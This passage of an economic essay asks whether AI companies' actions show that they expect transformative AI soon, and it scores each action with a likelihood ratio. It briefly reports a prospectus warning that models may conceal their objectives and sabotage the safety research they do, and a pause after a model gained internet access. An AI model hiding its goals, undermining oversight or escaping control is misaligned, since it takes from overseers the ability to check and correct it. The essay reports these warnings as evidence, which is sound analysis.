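Making a bold forecast costs a company less than building data centres, so it is weaker evidence of what the company believes. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a more than 60% chance that some AI model would do all the work of training its own successor before 2029. Because the forecast has a date and a probability, Clark will look foolish if such forecasts keep failing. But Anthropic raised $65 billion that month and listed its shares in November,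 two years before anyone can find out whether he was right.

Scientific American reports that some researchers are wary of such statements for this reason. Anthropic called for a pause in AI development days after it confidentially filed to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

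A forecast is more informative if the speaker has little to gain from it. Google funds DeepMind from its other businesses, so Hassabis has less need than Clark to excite investors. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, which sounds earlier than his January estimate of 5 to 10 years. He attributed this to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Part of the change may be wording, and Google still has customers and staff to impress. The ratio is therefore perhaps 1.2, compared with 1.1 for a typical forecast from a company raising money.

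High pay for researchers also does little to distinguish the two types. Patel says top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but a sceptic might also pay them a great deal. Anthropic's research compute cost roughly $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $13 billion. A researcher who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $130 million a year, whether or not transformative AI is coming.

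Whether a company pays its staff in cash or shares could reveal more about its beliefs than how much it pays them. A believer thinks its shares are too cheap, so it should prefer to pay in cash if it has enough. In the earlier example, where investors valued the company at $500 billion and insiders at $2.6 trillion, paying staff $100 million in shares would cost the existing owners $520 million by the insiders' estimate. A sceptic that thought investors were too optimistic would rather pay in shares. In practice both types use shares to keep staff from leaving, so only an unusual shift towards cash would be strong evidence of belief.

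### Keeping the best model back

A company that expects transformative AI soon may have a reason to keep its best model for its own research even when selling access to it would bring in more money than the research, but a company without that expectation has no such reason.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. Holding it back for four months probably cost the company some income. If a better model would have let Anthropic charge 10% more, the loss would have been about $1.5 billion at second-quarter sales.

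That is a substantial sum, but fear of the damage would be enough to explain it. A sceptical company that sold a tool for breaking into computers could expect lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Anthropic also had few spare chips to serve new demand, which made a release less valuable. The ratio is only about 1.2. It would be much higher if a developer held back a harmless model that it had the capacity to sell, and used it heavily for research.

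Anthropic doesn't seem to have made a habit of this. In September it was considering a new release to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The timing, before its share sale and soon after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, suggests that competition for customers influenced its releases a good deal.

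### Spending on AI that does research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, then worked with agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, "closing the loop", agents could build and train the next model. The Information reports that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026.

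Letting AI write code is weak evidence that a company expects transformative AI soon, because any software company might do it, especially one that sells a coding agent and learns from using it. The amount of compute a company gives to AI-driven research is better evidence. In the week in July that Anthropic measured, such research used about 12% of its research compute, which would be around $1.6 billion a year at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. But a company that doubted transformative AI was near would also spend that much if the agents did the work of 1,600 engineers who each cost $1 million a year.

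But Anthropic could have sold the compute it used to run the agents. Its customers paid about $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving them, and they wanted more than it could supply. At the same price, this capacity would have brought in nearly $11 billion a year. The true loss is probably smaller, since new customers might have paid less. A company that thought AI would remain a useful assistant for the next several years would also do some of this research to keep up with competitors, but it would have been more tempted to sell the compute. I would put the likelihood ratio at about 2, which raises a 50% probability to 67%.

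The same spending would reveal far more about a company's beliefs if the agents were still worse at research than the people they replaced. A company that doubted transformative AI was near would then wait for better agents, but one that expected it soon might pay to get practice using them.

### Having no product

Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product, and it chose to forgo all revenue. If it spent $1 billion a year, it would have three years to succeed or persuade investors to provide more money. A founder who expected transformative AI in 20 years would find this plan very hard to sustain.

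The main rival explanation is that famous researchers can get rich without selling anything, because a larger company may buy the business for its staff. Investors in new drugs also fund companies for years before there is anything to sell. Still, few sceptics would choose such a plan when AI products sell so well. If 4% of believers and 1% of sceptics would choose it, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability that someone who chose it is a believer rises from 50% to 80%.

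Several newer companies have raised money to pursue self-improving AI. The Information lists Recursive Superintelligence ($650 million) and Inherent ($50 million). These sums are weaker evidence, because a company can pursue self-improvement and sell something along the way. Ricursive, for example, raised $300 million and is making a product, AI tools for designing chips.

### Contracts that depend on arrival

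A company could show its belief clearly by accepting a contract that pays only if transformative AI arrives by a certain date. Suppose a supplier offered a developer either $1 billion in cash or $3 billion if transformative AI arrives within three years. A developer that valued money equally whether or not transformative AI arrived would take the second offer only if it thought the chance of arrival in that time was above one third. No AI company has publicly disclosed a contract like this.

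OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft came closest to showing that a company expected AGI soon. The original 2019 terms excluded AGI from what Microsoft could use, and under an October 2025 revision, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. A company that doubted AGI was near would have been readier to trade such terms for cash. But OpenAI began as a charity that promised to use AGI for everyone's benefit, so it had a reason to keep control of AGI even if it thought AGI was far off. The terms therefore deserve a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, meaning that a company that expected AGI soon would be about 1.3 times as likely to agree to them as one that didn't.

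The clause may reveal more about Microsoft, which agreed to lose its rights just when they would be most valuable. If Microsoft had expected that to happen soon, it would have demanded a lot in return.

### Insiders who keep their shares

An insider who expects transformative AI to multiply their company's value should want to keep their shares. But insiders usually have most of their wealth in the company, so how many shares to keep depends on how confident they are.

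Suppose Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, will be worth either $5 trillion or $200 billion, and an insider's entire wealth is in Anthropic. If money has logarithmic value to the insider, as it did for the charitable funder, and the insider holds the proceeds of any sale in cash, the best plan is as follows.

| Insider's probability of the $5 trillion outcome | Share of the holding to keep |
|---|---|
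| 25% | None |
| 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 90% | Nearly all |

At 50%, the insider thinks the shares are worth 73% more than the market price but should still sell almost two thirds of them. A large sale is therefore compatible with quite a strong belief. An insider who wants to give money away before transformative AI arrives has another reason to sell.

Keeping almost all of one's shares is more informative. Anthropic stated on the cover of its October prospectus that existing shareholders would sell alongside the company, but did not give an amount. Its seven co-founders eventually received about $2 billion from the listing. If they owned a tenth of the company together, they sold just over 1% of their shares, which is what someone near the bottom of the table would do.

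Founders often keep shares to keep control, but this explanation doesn't work well for Anthropic. Its founders' votes come from their special share, so they could sell their ordinary shares and still run the company. They may have other reasons not to sell. Newly listed companies usually restrict sales by insiders for some months, a large sale would alarm buyers, and the founders would owe tax. The ratio is about 1.3 for now, but it would rise if the founders still held nearly all their shares a year after they became free to sell.

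### What Anthropic told investors about AI improving AI

As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's business depends on "closing the loop", and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company told investors that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. It added that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

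The warnings alone prove little, because a cautious lawyer would include many dangers that the company thinks unlikely. Parekh counts 94 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. The claim about the business plan is stronger evidence, because shareholders could sue if Anthropic did not seriously intend to follow the plan. A sceptical company would more naturally have told investors that AI helps its engineers work faster, without saying that its survival depends on it.

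A sceptic might still adopt the stronger language if investors expected it and competitors were using it. The plan also doesn't necessarily imply a near date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the year of closing the loop only as "20XX", though Anthropic later warned investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. I would give the statement a ratio of 2.

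This statement, the spending on automated research and Clark's forecast all follow from a single plan, so the prospectus adds only a little evidence for someone who has already counted the spending.

### A verdict on each action

The ratios below are rough judgements. Ratios above 1 favour belief, and those below 1 favour scepticism. Multiplying them together would overstate the evidence, because many of the actions have a common cause. For instance, companies may sell both shares and adverts because their spending has outrun their revenue. *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) gives this gap as the reason AI companies need more investment.

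| Action | Ratio | Main reason | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches Sora | 0.8 | It used scarce chips, but was a doubtful business for a sceptic too | Records showing that it displaced important research |
| OpenAI closes Sora | 1.1 | It freed chips, but the app was losing users | Most of the chips going to research |
| Adverts in ChatGPT | 0.9 | They are cheap, and OpenAI needs money | Senior researchers moving to advertising |
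| OpenAI's "code red" | 0.9 | Losing customers threatens any developer | Proof that AGI research stopped for months |
| OpenAI's consumer device | 0.8 | It takes two years to earn anything | Evidence that better AI makes the device more valuable |
| Hiring sales staff | 1.0 | A salesperson pays back within a year | Hiring for work that pays only in the 2030s |
| Training on office skills | 0.8 | A sceptic can use the exercises for longer | Proof that varied practice speeds up later learning |
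| Big technology companies' data centres | 1.1 | Cloud customers and rivals justify most of them | Building far beyond what ordinary AI could repay |
| Anthropic's recent compute orders | 1.2 | Growth in ordinary sales explains much of the total | Firm orders that only trillions in revenue could cover |
| Anthropic's refusal of a $1 trillion order | 0.7 | Nearly every sceptic would refuse, but so would most believers | A refusal when the order no longer risked bankruptcy |
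| Exit clauses and late chip orders | 0.9 | Both types value flexibility, the sceptic slightly more | Paying a high price to leave contracts early |
| Anthropic's large cash reserve | 0.9 | Cash protects against late revenue as well as failure | Holding cash while turning down cheap, useful compute |
| Selling shares to the public | 1.0 | Both types need capital | Selling at a price that insiders call far too low |
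| Giving research most of the compute | 1.3 | Anthropic gives up profitable sales, partly to keep up with rivals | The same share without strong competitors |
| Giving safety about 6% of research compute | 1.0 | The share depends more on aims than on dates | A sharp rise as capability improves |
| Bold public forecasts | 1.1 | They cost little and help to raise money | The speaker staking a large sum on the date |
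| High pay for researchers | 1.1 | Small gains in efficiency are worth millions to anyone | A shift from shares to cash |
| OpenAI's pause after a model gained internet access | 1.1 | A sceptic would also stop after losing control of software | A long pause with no incident |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 1.2 | The cost is unclear, and the delay may please regulators | Proof that the chips were ready and stood idle |
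| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models | 1.3 | It matters most if AI speeds up research, but it costs little | Keeping the wait while a rival pulls ahead |
| Withholding Mythos | 1.2 | The danger of misuse explains it | Withholding a harmless model that the company could sell |
| Heavy use of AI for research | 2 | The compute could have earned much more from customers | Evidence that the agents already saved more than they cost |
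| Having no product | 4 | Few sceptics would turn down revenue | Talks to sell the company for its staff |
| OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft | 1.3 | It is worth more if AGI is near, but fits OpenAI's mission anyway | The price OpenAI accepted to change it |
| A contract that pays only on arrival (no known case) | 5 or more | A sceptic would expect to receive nothing | Signs that the company agreed to it for publicity |
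| Anthropic's founders keeping most of their shares | 1.3 | They don't need the shares for control, but may not be free to sell | Their holdings a year after restrictions end |
| Telling investors the business depends on AI improving AI | 2 | False claims invite lawsuits, though investors like the story | Internal budgets that don't match the plan |
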